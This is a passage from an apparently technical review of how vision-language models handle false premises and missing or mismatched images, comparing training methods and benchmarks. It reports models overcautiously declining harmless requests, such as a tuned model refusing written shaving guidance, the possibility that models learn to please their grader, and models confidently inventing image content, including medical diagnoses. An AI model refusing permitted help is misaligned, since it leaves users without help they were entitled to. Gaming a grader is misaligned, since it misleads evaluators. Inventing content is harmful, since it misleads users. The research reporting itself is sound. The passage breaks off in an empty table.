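| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tuned on KoNA | 86% | 72% | 91% | 87% |
| InternVL3-2B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
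| InternVL3-2B, tuned on KoNA | 86% | 82% | 92% | 90% |

GPT-5 lost 49 percentage points on false premises when the request became compound, but no more than 10 in any other category. Handling two requests at once was therefore not its main difficulty. The single false-premise questions ask directly about the false detail, such as whether a calf's ear tag is orange, while the compound ones assume the tag is orange and ask what the cow beside the calf is doing. The drop resembles the one on PVFH-Bench between existence questions and presupposing questions.

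Prompting helped with some problems more than others. Kim, Jang and Kim raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's compound average from 34% to 79% with a prompt that gave a rule for each category, but GPT-5's score on compound false premises rose only from 14% to 18%. The prompt included an instruction not to take incorrect premises as true but none to mention the error, so GPT-5 may have recognised some falsehoods without pointing them out.

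Fine-tuning worked better. The team first trained two small models to reproduce the target answers to 1,200 requests, of which 1,000 were compound, 100 single and 100 fully answerable. They then used reinforcement learning on another 100 requests. The models produced several replies to each, GPT-5-mini graded them, and training made the better ones more likely. The reward for a reply was:

- 1 if it handled the problem correctly and contained no factual error in the answerable part
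- 0.7 if it handled the problem correctly but got the answerable part wrong
- 0 if it did not handle the problem correctly

A model thus earned more for correcting a premise and then answering wrongly than for answering correctly and leaving the premise alone.

GPT-5-mini supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the models could have learned to write replies that it scores highly. But this cannot explain most of the gain on false premises, because InternVL3-2B already scored 82% on compound false premises before reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 74%. GPT-5-mini's grades also matched those of human graders on about 95% of 640 replies.

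The training and test requests came from the same process, which may have made the test easier for the tuned models. The tuned models also improved on 250 questions from blind people that mixed answerable and unanswerable parts. InternVL3-2B rose from 32% to 72%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39% to 73%. The researchers selected these questions but did not rewrite them.

The gains came with a small loss on fully answerable requests, where InternVL3-2B fell from 77% to 70% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 73% to 71%. One tuned model correctly said that it could not physically shave a barber's customer, but also declined to give the written guidance it could have provided. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) describes a similar problem in safety work, where overcautious models decline harmless requests.

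KoNA's targets for false premises put the answer first and the correction second. This suits a reader who mainly wants the answer, but a model writes from left to right, so it has to answer before it has stated that the premise is false. Putting the correction first would let the rest of the reply build on it, and might make the model less likely to describe zebras and then say there are none. Kim, Jang and Kim did not compare the two orders. If the question is "Why are the umbrellas black?" and the image shows no black umbrellas, the correction has to come first because there is nothing to explain.

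### Correcting every slip or answering the evident question

Researchers disagree about whether a model should point out every mistake in a question. KoNA counts a reply as wrong if it answers the question but leaves the false detail uncorrected. Ma and colleagues call such a reply cooperation and do not treat it as an error in itself. In one of their examples, a question about the colour of a pizza's crust wrongly placed the pizza near an oven. The model replied that the crust was golden-brown and did not mention the oven.

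People often do the same. Linguists call it accommodation when a listener adjusts to what a speaker presupposes, even if it is false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes that how readily people do this depends strongly on plausibility and context. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) observes that real questions about images are often informal and leave much unsaid. Someone who wants to know about the crust gains nothing from a remark about the oven, and frequent remarks like this would make a conversation tiresome.

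Corrections can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues found that models wrongly corrected about 1% of true descriptions. Suppose a model makes this mistake at the same rate in ordinary use, 2% of users' questions contain a false premise, and the model catches half of those. Out of 10,000 questions, it would rightly correct 100 and wrongly correct 98, so almost half of its corrections would contradict a user who was right.

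A user may take a confident answer as confirmation of everything in the question. This is a particular risk for blind users, who cannot check the picture themselves. The risk also matters when the false premise is misinformation. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* tested text-only models on blatantly false political claims, and the models had trouble rejecting them.

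Leaving a false premise uncorrected is also ambiguous. Ma and colleagues point out that the model may be cooperating or may not have noticed the mistake. The two are impossible to tell apart in training data. Suppose the target for "What are the people doing while the zebras stand on the rocks?" is "They are watching them." A builder might intend this as tactful cooperation, but it would teach a model to accept the false premise about the zebras.

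The reply "They are watching the elephants" avoids much of this difficulty. It gives the true detail without drawing attention to the mistake, and this kind of reply counts as a correction under the grading instructions of both KoNA and FPCO-Dialog. It adds no extra sentence, and the model has to use the image to produce the word "elephants". This makes it a good training target for minor slips. But a user could overlook the changed word, so a serious mistake, such as one about which bottle contains the medicine, still needs an explicit correction.

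## Choosing the ratio of negatives and the training method

Once the negative instructions are ready, a developer has to decide how many positive ones to mix in and how to train on the mixture. A model trained on too few negatives keeps accepting false premises, but too many negatives, or training that changes the model too much, will make it start rejecting questions with true premises.

### LRV-Instruction's ratio test

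Liu and colleagues tested the ratio directly in the first version of the LRV-Instruction paper. They trained a model based on MiniGPT-4 on five mixtures and had it answer only "Yes" or "No". The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies, counting a correct answer to a positive instruction as accepting its premise. As in the analysis of POPE, d′ measures how well a model distinguishes positive from negative instructions, and a negative c means that it leans towards "yes".

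| Positive to negative | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives only | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 2:1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 1:1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| 1:2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Negatives only | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.8 | +1.7 |

When trained only on positives, the model accepted almost every false premise. With one negative for every two positives, it caught half of them, and its accuracy on positives fell by two percentage points. With equal numbers of each, it caught 85% and lost another three points on positives. With two negatives for every positive, it gained only one more point on negatives and lost five more on positives. When trained only on negatives, it tended to answer "no" instead of "yes" and got just a tenth of the positives right.

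d′ rose from 0.2 to 2.4, so the mixed training taught the model to separate true premises from false ones. If the negatives had only made the model more likely to say "no", c would have risen and d′ would have stayed the same. The model may have relied partly on wording, because the test instructions came from the same prompts as the training data, and phrases such as "isn't he?" could have signaled some of the false premises.

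Accuracy on negatives was 35 points lower at 2:1 than at 1:1, a much larger gap than we would expect from the earlier information argument. When a third of the premises are false, the image adds 0.92 bits about whether to accept one, close to the 1 bit it adds when half are false. A model's earlier training probably matters too. Liu and colleagues point out that MiniGPT-4 had already been trained on a large number of image-caption pairs, all of them positive, and suggest this is why 1:2 worked about as well as 1:1. A model with different earlier training might need a different ratio.

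The test covers one dataset and one model from 2023, and yes-or-no answers cannot show whether the model would correct a false premise in its own words. Liu and colleagues also trained only the linear layer that passes image features to the language model. If the language model is trained as well, as the LLaVA team did, the negatives can change its replies more.

The first two rows also leave a wide gap between them, and many real training sets would fall into it. For example, adding 20,000 negatives to 500,000 positives gives a ratio of 25:1. The HaloQuest experiments, which added about 2,700 false-premise examples to training on ordinary questions, suggest that small numbers can help. The first version of LRV-Instruction was itself unbalanced, with a ratio of about 2.4:1.

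### Which positives to mix in

A 1:1 ratio of negatives to positives can mean different things, depending on the positives. Wu and colleagues trained their Antidote models on 20,000 examples: 5,000 false presuppositions, 5,000 true ones, 2,000 questions about whether an object exists, and 8,000 requests to describe the image. The true presuppositions have the same form as the false ones, so the model has to use the image to tell them apart.

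*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also used a 1:1 mixture to train models to decline questions that cannot be answered from the image. It combined 5,000 examples of such questions with 5,000 from RLHF-V, an existing set of training pairs for vision-language models, to prevent both too much refusal and too little. But the RLHF-V examples were not written to match the unanswerable questions, so a model could learn to refuse anything phrased like an unanswerable question and answer everything else. Matching the form of the positives and negatives is probably at least as important as matching their number.

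### Copying an answer or preferring it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the method used in LRV-Instruction, trains the model to reproduce a target answer, such as "There is no zebra". A wrong answer such as "The zebra is grazing" becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, since the loss does not specifically penalize it.

Preference optimisation uses both answers. Each training example has a preferred response y⁺, which rejects the premise, and a dispreferred response y⁻, which accepts it. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). With x for the image and question, π for the model being trained and π₀ for a fixed copy of it from before training, the loss for one pair is

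L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Suppose training makes the correction four times as likely as before and the grazing answer half as likely. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.21, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The loss would fall by the same amount if the correction stayed as likely as before and the grazing answer became one-eighth as likely. DPO can therefore make a model less likely to give a false answer without making it more likely to give the right one.

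Wu and colleagues had each model produce its own pairs. They asked it the question normally, and its answer became y⁻. Then they asked again with a hint, such as the fact that there is no bridge in the picture, and the new answer became y⁺. They left the hint out during training, so the model had to learn to give the second answer from the image alone. They discarded pairs whose answers were too similar for the model to learn much from, which removed about 15% of the examples.

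To test the result, the team built CP-Bench, which has 500 questions that presuppose something absent from a photograph and 500 that presuppose something present. GPT-4o judged the replies. Because the two halves are equal in size, the published precision P and recall R give the false rejection rate, R(1/P − 1).

| Model | False premises caught | True premises rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 9.6% | 2% |
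| LLaVA-1.5-13B with Antidote | 78.3% | 9% |
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 7% |
| LLaVA-Next-Mistral-7B with Antidote | 74.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.0% | 19% |

The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B went from catching 3.0% of false premises to 73.1%, but its reported precision is inconsistent with its other scores, so its rate of false rejection is uncertain. The large gains came with a large rise in false rejection, even though half of the presupposing questions in training had true premises. The two strongest commercial models in the comparison also rejected 19% of the true premises, so some of these rejections may be due to doubtful premises or to GPT-4o misjudging replies.

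A model seems to need preference pairs about false presuppositions, not just preference optimisation, to learn to reject them. Wu and colleagues also tested HA-DPO, which applies DPO to errors in what models say about images. It slightly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE, but the model's F1 on CP-Bench fell from 5.7 to 4.7. With Antidote, the same model reached an F1 of 78.4 on CP-Bench.

To compare DPO with SFT, the team then used SFT to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to copy the corrected answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how much training can change the model. The first column of scores is F1 on a second, computer-generated part of CP-Bench. MMBench tests general ability with images.

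| Training | CP-Bench F1 | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 86.07 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 67.8 | 85.14 | 59.6 |
| DPO, rank 32 | 12.7 | 86.68 | 64.1 |
| DPO, rank 64 | 82.9 | 87.89 | 65.4 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 87.8 | 85.67 | 47.3 |

At rank 64, DPO improved the model's handling of false premises more than SFT did, without lowering its MMBench score. But at rank 32 DPO barely improved its handling of false premises, at rank 128 the model's general ability fell by 17 points, and at rank 256 the model stopped working. DPO's advantage therefore depends on one good setting. Wu and colleagues report four settings for DPO and a single result for SFT, and a more carefully tuned SFT run might have closed part of the gap.

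### Rewarding a correct verdict

Li and colleagues, who built the Judge Before Answer dataset, used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of G replies to the same question, and each receives a reward r. The score that decides how training treats reply i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

Suppose a model writes four replies to "What are the people doing while the zebras stand on the rocks?" One rejects the premise that there are zebras and earns a reward of 1, and the other three accept it and earn 0. Each reply's score is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the rejection scores +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a penalty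 for moving too far from the starting model.

If all four replies accept the zebras, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore strengthen a behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, but it gets no signal from a false premise that the model never catches. This is a good reason to begin with SFT, as Li and colleagues did.

Their version, JBA-GRPO, has three rewards:

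- The format reward is for following the required layout, with the reasoning in a marked section before the answer.
- The answer reward is for reaching the correct final answer.
- The reasoning reward comes from a language model that judges whether the reasoning is coherent, relevant to the question and consistent with the answer.

The reasoning reward is meant to catch replies that reach the right verdict by luck or contradict themselves. The criteria Li and colleagues list for it do not include whether the reasoning matches the image, so a coherent argument based on an imagined detail could still earn the reward.

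They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, and its score on their main measure, "false premise coverage", rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. The formula they print for this measure adds up the model's verdicts without comparing them with the right answers, so a model that always gave a verdict would score 100% even if every verdict was wrong. However, the published scores are consistent with plain accuracy on a test with equal numbers of true and false premises. If so, their two precision figures imply that after training the model caught about 70% of false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly rejected about 11% of true ones, down from 12%.

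This gain is much smaller than Antidote's, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a far better baseline than the LLaVA models. It also did not become more cautious. Its accuracy rose most, by 4.3 points, on premises about relations, scenes and emotions, where it had been weakest.

It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues do not report the model's score after SFT alone, and they had the model examine the premise in writing before answering, which could help by itself. The KoNA experiments separated the two stages, and reinforcement learning did not improve on SFT for compound requests with false premises.

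### Four methods on the same unanswerable questions

Zhu and colleagues' MoHoBench has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, and a model should decline to answer all of them. Some have false premises. Others need outside knowledge, ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or refer too vaguely to something in the image. The team kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. The 28 models they tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average.

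In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared four training methods on 900 of these questions. The methods were SFT, DPO, ORPO (which adds a preference term to SFT) and SimPO (a preference method that needs no fixed copy of the original model). They trained three models on 10,000 examples and had a Qwen3.5 model judge the replies. The table gives the share of questions refused and, in brackets, the share of replies that mixed refusal with an attempt to answer.

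| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

SFT and ORPO, the two methods that train a model to copy a target answer, made all three models refuse most of the questions. They also produced many mixed replies, up to 30.8% for SFT when the prompt also invited refusal. DPO worked about as well as these two on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but had little effect on InternVL3-8B, and SimPO had little effect on any of the three models.

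Suresh and colleagues treat mixed replies as a flaw, which they usually are when the image does not contain the answer. For example, a model that says it cannot know a woman's name and then calls her Anna has not really declined. But when a question has a false premise, the best reply often rejects the premise and then answers the question the user evidently meant, and the judge might well label that reply as mixed. The published rates combine all four kinds of question, so they do not show how many of the mixed replies were good corrections.

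Only 188 of the 900 questions have false premises, and the results for trained models are not broken down by question type. A refusal rate of 90% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model rejects false premises, because a model that refused all the other questions and none of the false-premise ones would still reach 79%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the same four methods to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They also had GPT-4o rate the reasons given for refusing on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means no explanation and 7 or more means a clear explanation that fits the image.

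| Training | Refused, Zhu and colleagues | Refused, Suresh and colleagues | Quality of reasons, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.7% | 6.99 |
| SFT | 98.9% | 94.9% | 3.10 |
| DPO | 83.0% | 88.7% | 6.20 |
| ORPO | 97.5% | 94.2% | 3.69 |
| SimPO | 99.6% | 38.9% | 5.44 |

The two teams' results are close for every method except SimPO, where they differ by 61 points. The teams used different test questions and judges, but that would have affected the other methods as well, so a difference in training settings is a more likely cause. A method's effect on a model also depends on its settings, as with Antidote's LoRA rank.

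The models' reasons became much worse after SFT and ORPO, even though GPT-4o and o1 had polished the preferred answers. DPO kept most of the quality but led to fewer refusals. Two InternVL2.5 models also gave better reasons after DPO than after the other methods, though only the smaller one refused fewer questions than after SFT.

### The missing check for false rejection

A model that refused every question would score 100% on MoHoBench, so the results also need a test for needless refusal. Suresh and colleagues asked every trained model to explain what is in each of the 176 test images, and none refused. This shows that the models don't refuse everything, but a request for a description presupposes nothing specific about the image. It also differs in form from all the questions the models had learned to refuse, so a model could tell them apart without checking any premise. Questions about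 things that are in the picture would have been a harder and more useful test, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no matched set of answerable questions.

They also used 650 questions from MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images. The scores changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, which is within the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues found no large losses on MMMU in their main experiment either. But when they trained only on COCO photographs, to see whether the refusals would carry over to HaloQuest's more unusual pictures, DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate to 99.9% and cut its MMMU score from 50.9% to 17.0%. Most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, so a score that low suggests the model often failed to pick an option, perhaps because it was refusing. SimPO and ORPO caused no such drop in the same experiment.

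### What a prompt can do without training

Suresh and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the untrained models' prompts. An evidence-aware instruction was to refuse, with an explanation, if the image did not contain enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. A general one was to refuse anything that should not be answered, with no description of what that included. These two raised refusal by 18 to 45 points across the three models. A third, about harmful requests, included a direction to answer safe questions normally, and it changed refusal by −2 to +13 points.

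For the untrained models, results are available only for the 188 false-premise questions. The figures are the share of these questions that each model refused.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence-aware, before the question | Evidence-aware, after the question | Safety, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 28.2% | 67.0% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.8% | 88.8% | 86.2% | 73.4% |
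| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 78.7% |

The two larger models already rejected most false premises, and adding one sentence to the prompt raised their rejection rate to around 90%. But without an instruction, they declined to answer subjective questions less than 7% of the time. Much of the extra refusal that training produced on the full set may therefore have come from questions unrelated to false premises.

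For InternVL3-2B, the safety instruction worked as well as the evidence-aware one when both came after the question, even though the safety instruction does not mention evidence. Both ask for an explanation, which may lead the model to compare the question with the picture or may just make it more wary. The study cannot separate these possibilities because it did not test the instructions on questions with true premises.

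Small changes to a prompt can also have unpredictable effects. Moving the evidence-aware instruction from before the question to after it lowered overall refusal by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Depending on the model and instruction, the move changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of questions, often from answer to refusal on some and from refusal to answer on others. These opposite changes offset each other in the overall refusal rate, so a developer who checks only that rate could miss most of them.

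There is an option between prompting and training. Suresh and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over questions it had refused and over questions it had answered, and took the difference as a direction, v. While the model was running, they shifted its state h at one layer by a fixed amount α:

h′ = h + α · v/‖v‖

This shift raised refusal by 1 to 15 points beyond what the prompt achieved, and the models still described every image when asked to. Shifts of the same size in random directions did not have this effect. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it gives less control than training because only the size of the shift can be adjusted.

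### Deciding for a particular use

The best ratio depends on how common false premises are in use and how much harm they do. Suppose a share s of questions has a false premise, and accepting one is k times as bad as mishandling a sound question. With A⁺ and A⁻ for a model's accuracy on positives and negatives, the expected harm per question is

(1 − s)(1 − A⁺) + k · s · (1 − A⁻)

If 2% of questions have false premises, the figures from Liu and colleagues' test imply that training on positives alone is best when k, the relative harm of accepting a false premise, is below about 2.2. The 2:1 mixture is best when k is between 2.2 and 4.2, and the 1:1 mixture is best above that. The 1:2 mixture would make sense only if k were about 245. k may be close to 1 for casual questions about holiday photos, but it is far higher when a blind user asks about a medicine bottle. These thresholds come from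 one 2023 model, but a developer can repeat the calculation with the two accuracies of any model. A 1:1 mixture is a reasonable starting point, provided the positives resemble the negatives in form.

SFT is the most dependable way to change a model's behavior, and the KoNA results suggest that it can be enough on its own. Its main risks are false rejection and refusals with poor reasons, so the target answers should contain full corrections. DPO is worth trying if SFT damages other abilities, but it needs more careful tuning. Reinforcement learning is suitable when the model already catches some false premises and a program or another model can reliably check the verdict. Compute is rarely the obstacle with small models. Suresh and colleagues' runs on 10,000 examples took between half an hour and four hours, with SFT the fastest for each model.

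Prompting is the obvious first step with a recent model, and the only option if the developer cannot train it. It may be enough if the model already detects most false premises and only has to be told that it can point them out. It is less likely to be enough when the false detail is incidental to the question, as in KoNA's compound requests. There, a detailed prompt barely helped GPT-5 with false premises, but training worked well for small models.

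## When the image itself is blank or wrong

Negative instructions prepare a model for questions with false premises about a valid image. A reasonable question can also arrive with no image, or with one the user didn't mean to send. An upload can fail, an app can drop an attachment, and a hospital system can send another patient's scan. If the model answers anyway, the result is a mirage, and the user may not notice because the reply reads just like one based on the right image.

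### Questions sent without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, named this failure and tested it by sending questions as plain text, with no image. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories. GPT-5 checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

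The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time, averaged across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its invented diagnoses were skewed towards disease, often serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack.

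The team then added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", a kind of instruction common in model evaluations. This made mirages more frequent in every model except one that was using extended reasoning, and most models now produced them 90% to 100% of the time. A likely reason is that the instruction itself contains the false premise that there is visual evidence. The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect, including in the companies' own chat apps, which otherwise noticed missing images more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces. Some of Phantom-0's questions already included "Answer based on the image", so the 60% figure may partly reflect this effect too.

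By contrast, the evidence-aware prompts that Suresh and colleagues tested made models refuse more often. They included instructions for cases where the image did not contain enough evidence. Telling a model to rely on the evidence seems to help only if the prompt also allows for the evidence being absent.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a much lower rate for GPT-5 on a similar test, in which the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. GPT-5 gave confident answers about the missing charts 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The 9% rate is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on Phantom-0, but the tests differ in several ways. OpenAI used only chart questions and ran GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and it may have counted confident answers differently. The comparison with o3 is good evidence of improvement because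 OpenAI gave both models the same test, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 notices missing images in general.

A mirage can also be correct, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a guess. The team also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

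To make benchmarks depend more on vision, the team dropped every question that any of the compared models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. After this filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so as well as removing easy questions, the filter probably favoured those whose wording points towards a wrong answer. That would make the remaining score a poor measure of a model's visual ability.

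### Images that do not match the question

Wrong images are harder to test than missing ones, because a question can fit an image it was not written for. The Unsolvable Problem Detection benchmark tests whether models withhold an answer when the image and question are incompatible. According to Ahmed and colleagues, its builders created the mismatches by shuffling the image-question pairs within an existing benchmark. When Ahmed and colleagues swapped images in a similar way in MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, they had to set aside 368 of 1,396 questions. Of these, 154 were so general (for example, which image is brighter) that another image might answer them.

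In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with four versions of each input: the right image, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The ten domains included medical scans, documents and video frames. They ran each model with an ordinary prompt, and again with an added instruction to label the image as related, unrelated or blank. The table converts their published rates into shares of the bad images.

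| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Labelled the bad image as related |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6% | 79.5% |

The first column overstates the problem. The judge looked only for uncertainty in the reply, so a model that openly described the wrong picture could still count as producing a mirage. When Ahmed and colleagues checked a similar judge against human labels, people agreed with only 48% of the mirages it reported. Even so, the gap between the columns is large for the three frontier models. They could usually recognise a bad image when asked about it, but often did not mention it unprompted. Similarly, models can deny that an object is present when asked directly, then accept a question that assumes it is there.

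### How TIDE teaches a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues developed a training method for this problem, called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). It pairs every training question with four images:

| Image | Target response |
|---|---|
| The right image | The ordinary answer |
| A black image | The model can't answer because the image is blank |
| A wrong image from the same domain | The model can't answer because the image does not show what the question is about |
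| A wrong image from another domain | The same as for the other wrong image |

The wording of a question cannot reveal whether to answer it, because each question appears with all four images. The right response is an answer in one case out of four, so the image supplies

−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits

of information about whether to answer or decline. In training on valid pairs alone, it supplies none.

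TIDE has two stages. The first trains only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. For each question, it compares five candidate images, one of them right. With s₀ for the similarity between the question and the right image, and s₁ to s₄ for the others, the loss is

L₁ = −log [ exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2) ]

with the sum running from k = 0 to 4. If all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If the right image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, it falls to about 0.43. This stage trains the connector to match questions with images, but it involves no answers.

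The second stage is supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. It trains the language model to reproduce the four target responses, giving each kind of image equal weight:

L₂ = −¼ [ log p(a | q, v) + log p(d₁ | q, ∅) + log p(d₂ | q, v′) + log p(d₂ | q, v″) ]

Here a is the ordinary answer to question q, v is the right image, ∅ is the black image, v′ is a wrong image from the same domain, and v″ is a wrong image from another domain. d₁ and d₂ are the two ways of declining. The 3,000 questions give 12,000 examples, but the short training run draws from this set only 3,200 times.

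The second stage accounts for most of the drop in the mirage rate. In a preliminary study with one model, the second stage alone cut the rate from 0.759 to 0.097, and adding the first stage lowered it only to 0.094. On MMStar, the first stage helped a little more, lowering the rate from 0.073 to 0.052. Ahmed and colleagues also prove that a contrast between right and wrong images can rule out models that ignore the image. But the proof is for a different formula from L₁, and training with that formula barely changed the mirage rate. For a developer, the important part of TIDE is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on the right set of examples.

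### How accurate the judge is

Most of TIDE's results depend on GPT-5.5, which read each question, a caption of the image actually shown and the model's reply. A reply to a bad image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed. A reply that described the missing subject as though it were there always counted as a mirage.

To check these verdicts, two people labelled 420 replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. With the replies weighted to match the full set, the judge caught 95.7% of the mirages that people found, but people agreed with only 60.4% of the mirages it reported. Across the five versions of the model in this check, the mirage rate was 0.390 based on the judge's labels and 0.246 based on the human labels.

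The main finding still holds after this correction. Training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate by about 70% according to both the judge and humans. The rate fell from 0.448 before training to 0.139 after both stages according to the judge, and from 0.394 to 0.118 according to humans.

The claim that the first stage alone raises the mirage rate is less well supported. After this stage, the rate was 0.697 according to the judge but 0.348 by human labels, slightly below the untrained model's. Part of the difference seems to come from garbled replies, which the judge counted as mirages and people labelled separately. The first stage may have damaged the model's replies without making it more likely to invent image content.

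The judge was also much more reliable on black images than on wrong ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people was 0.91 for black images, 0.60 for wrong images from the same domain and 0.37 for wrong images from another domain. The human annotators also found wrong images difficult. They disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to wrong images from the same domain, but on only 13 of 140 replies to black images.

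### Results across ten models

Ahmed and colleagues applied the full method to ten base models. They repeated the training with different random seeds for three of them, which made 15 runs in all. The test used 1,000 held-out questions, each with all four kinds of image, and shared no images or questions with the training set. The mirage rate fell in every run. It ranged from 0.450 to 0.882 before training and from 0.029 to 0.181 after. The team had used some of the test material during development, but the rates after training were similarly low, at 0.020 to 0.120, on 288 questions from material they had not used.

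Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same domain. The figures below are averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, from another domain | Mirage | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Mirage | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Right | False rejection | 0.026 | 0.148 |

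A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and it can easily tell a street sign from an X-ray. To reject a wrong image from the same domain, it has to compare the details of the question and the image, which may not reveal a mismatch. For instance, "Is there a fracture?" is a sensible question about any chest X-ray. If the model cannot tell the right X-ray from another patient's, one training example teaches it to answer and the other teaches it to decline. The loss is then lowest when the model declines half the time on both, which would give a mirage rate and a false rejection rate of 0.5.

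The preliminary study found signs of this. Domains with more mirages on same-domain images also tended to have more false rejections (rank correlation 0.82), and pathology and radiology were the worst on both. More training on images is unlikely to solve this part of the problem. Checking the patient number attached to the file would be more reliable.

Before training, the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL models fell with size, from 0.450 at 7 billion parameters to 0.386 at 32 billion and 0.281 at 72 billion. Hong and Quan found no such benefit from size, but they tested only black images. TIDE lowered the rates of the two larger models to 0.105 and 0.101.

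The training also carried over to new subjects. When the team left one domain out of the second stage and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 0.090, close to the 0.085 of models trained with both stages on all ten domains. On MMStar, the rate fell from 0.380 to 0.052 with almost no change in accuracy. But these tests all used black or swapped images, as the training did, so they are weak evidence about other faults, such as a corrupted file or a badly cropped photograph. The team found some evidence by blurring valid images. As the blur increased, a model trained with the second stage alone declined more often, from 22% of the time to 75%, which suggests that its decisions depended partly on how much detail was visible.

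### Which training examples matter

To find out which examples produced the effect, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using only the second stage, and tested each version on 500 questions. The first four columns of figures are mirage rates, and the last two concern valid images.

| Training examples | All bad images | Black | Same domain | Other domain | False rejection | Accuracy |
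|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
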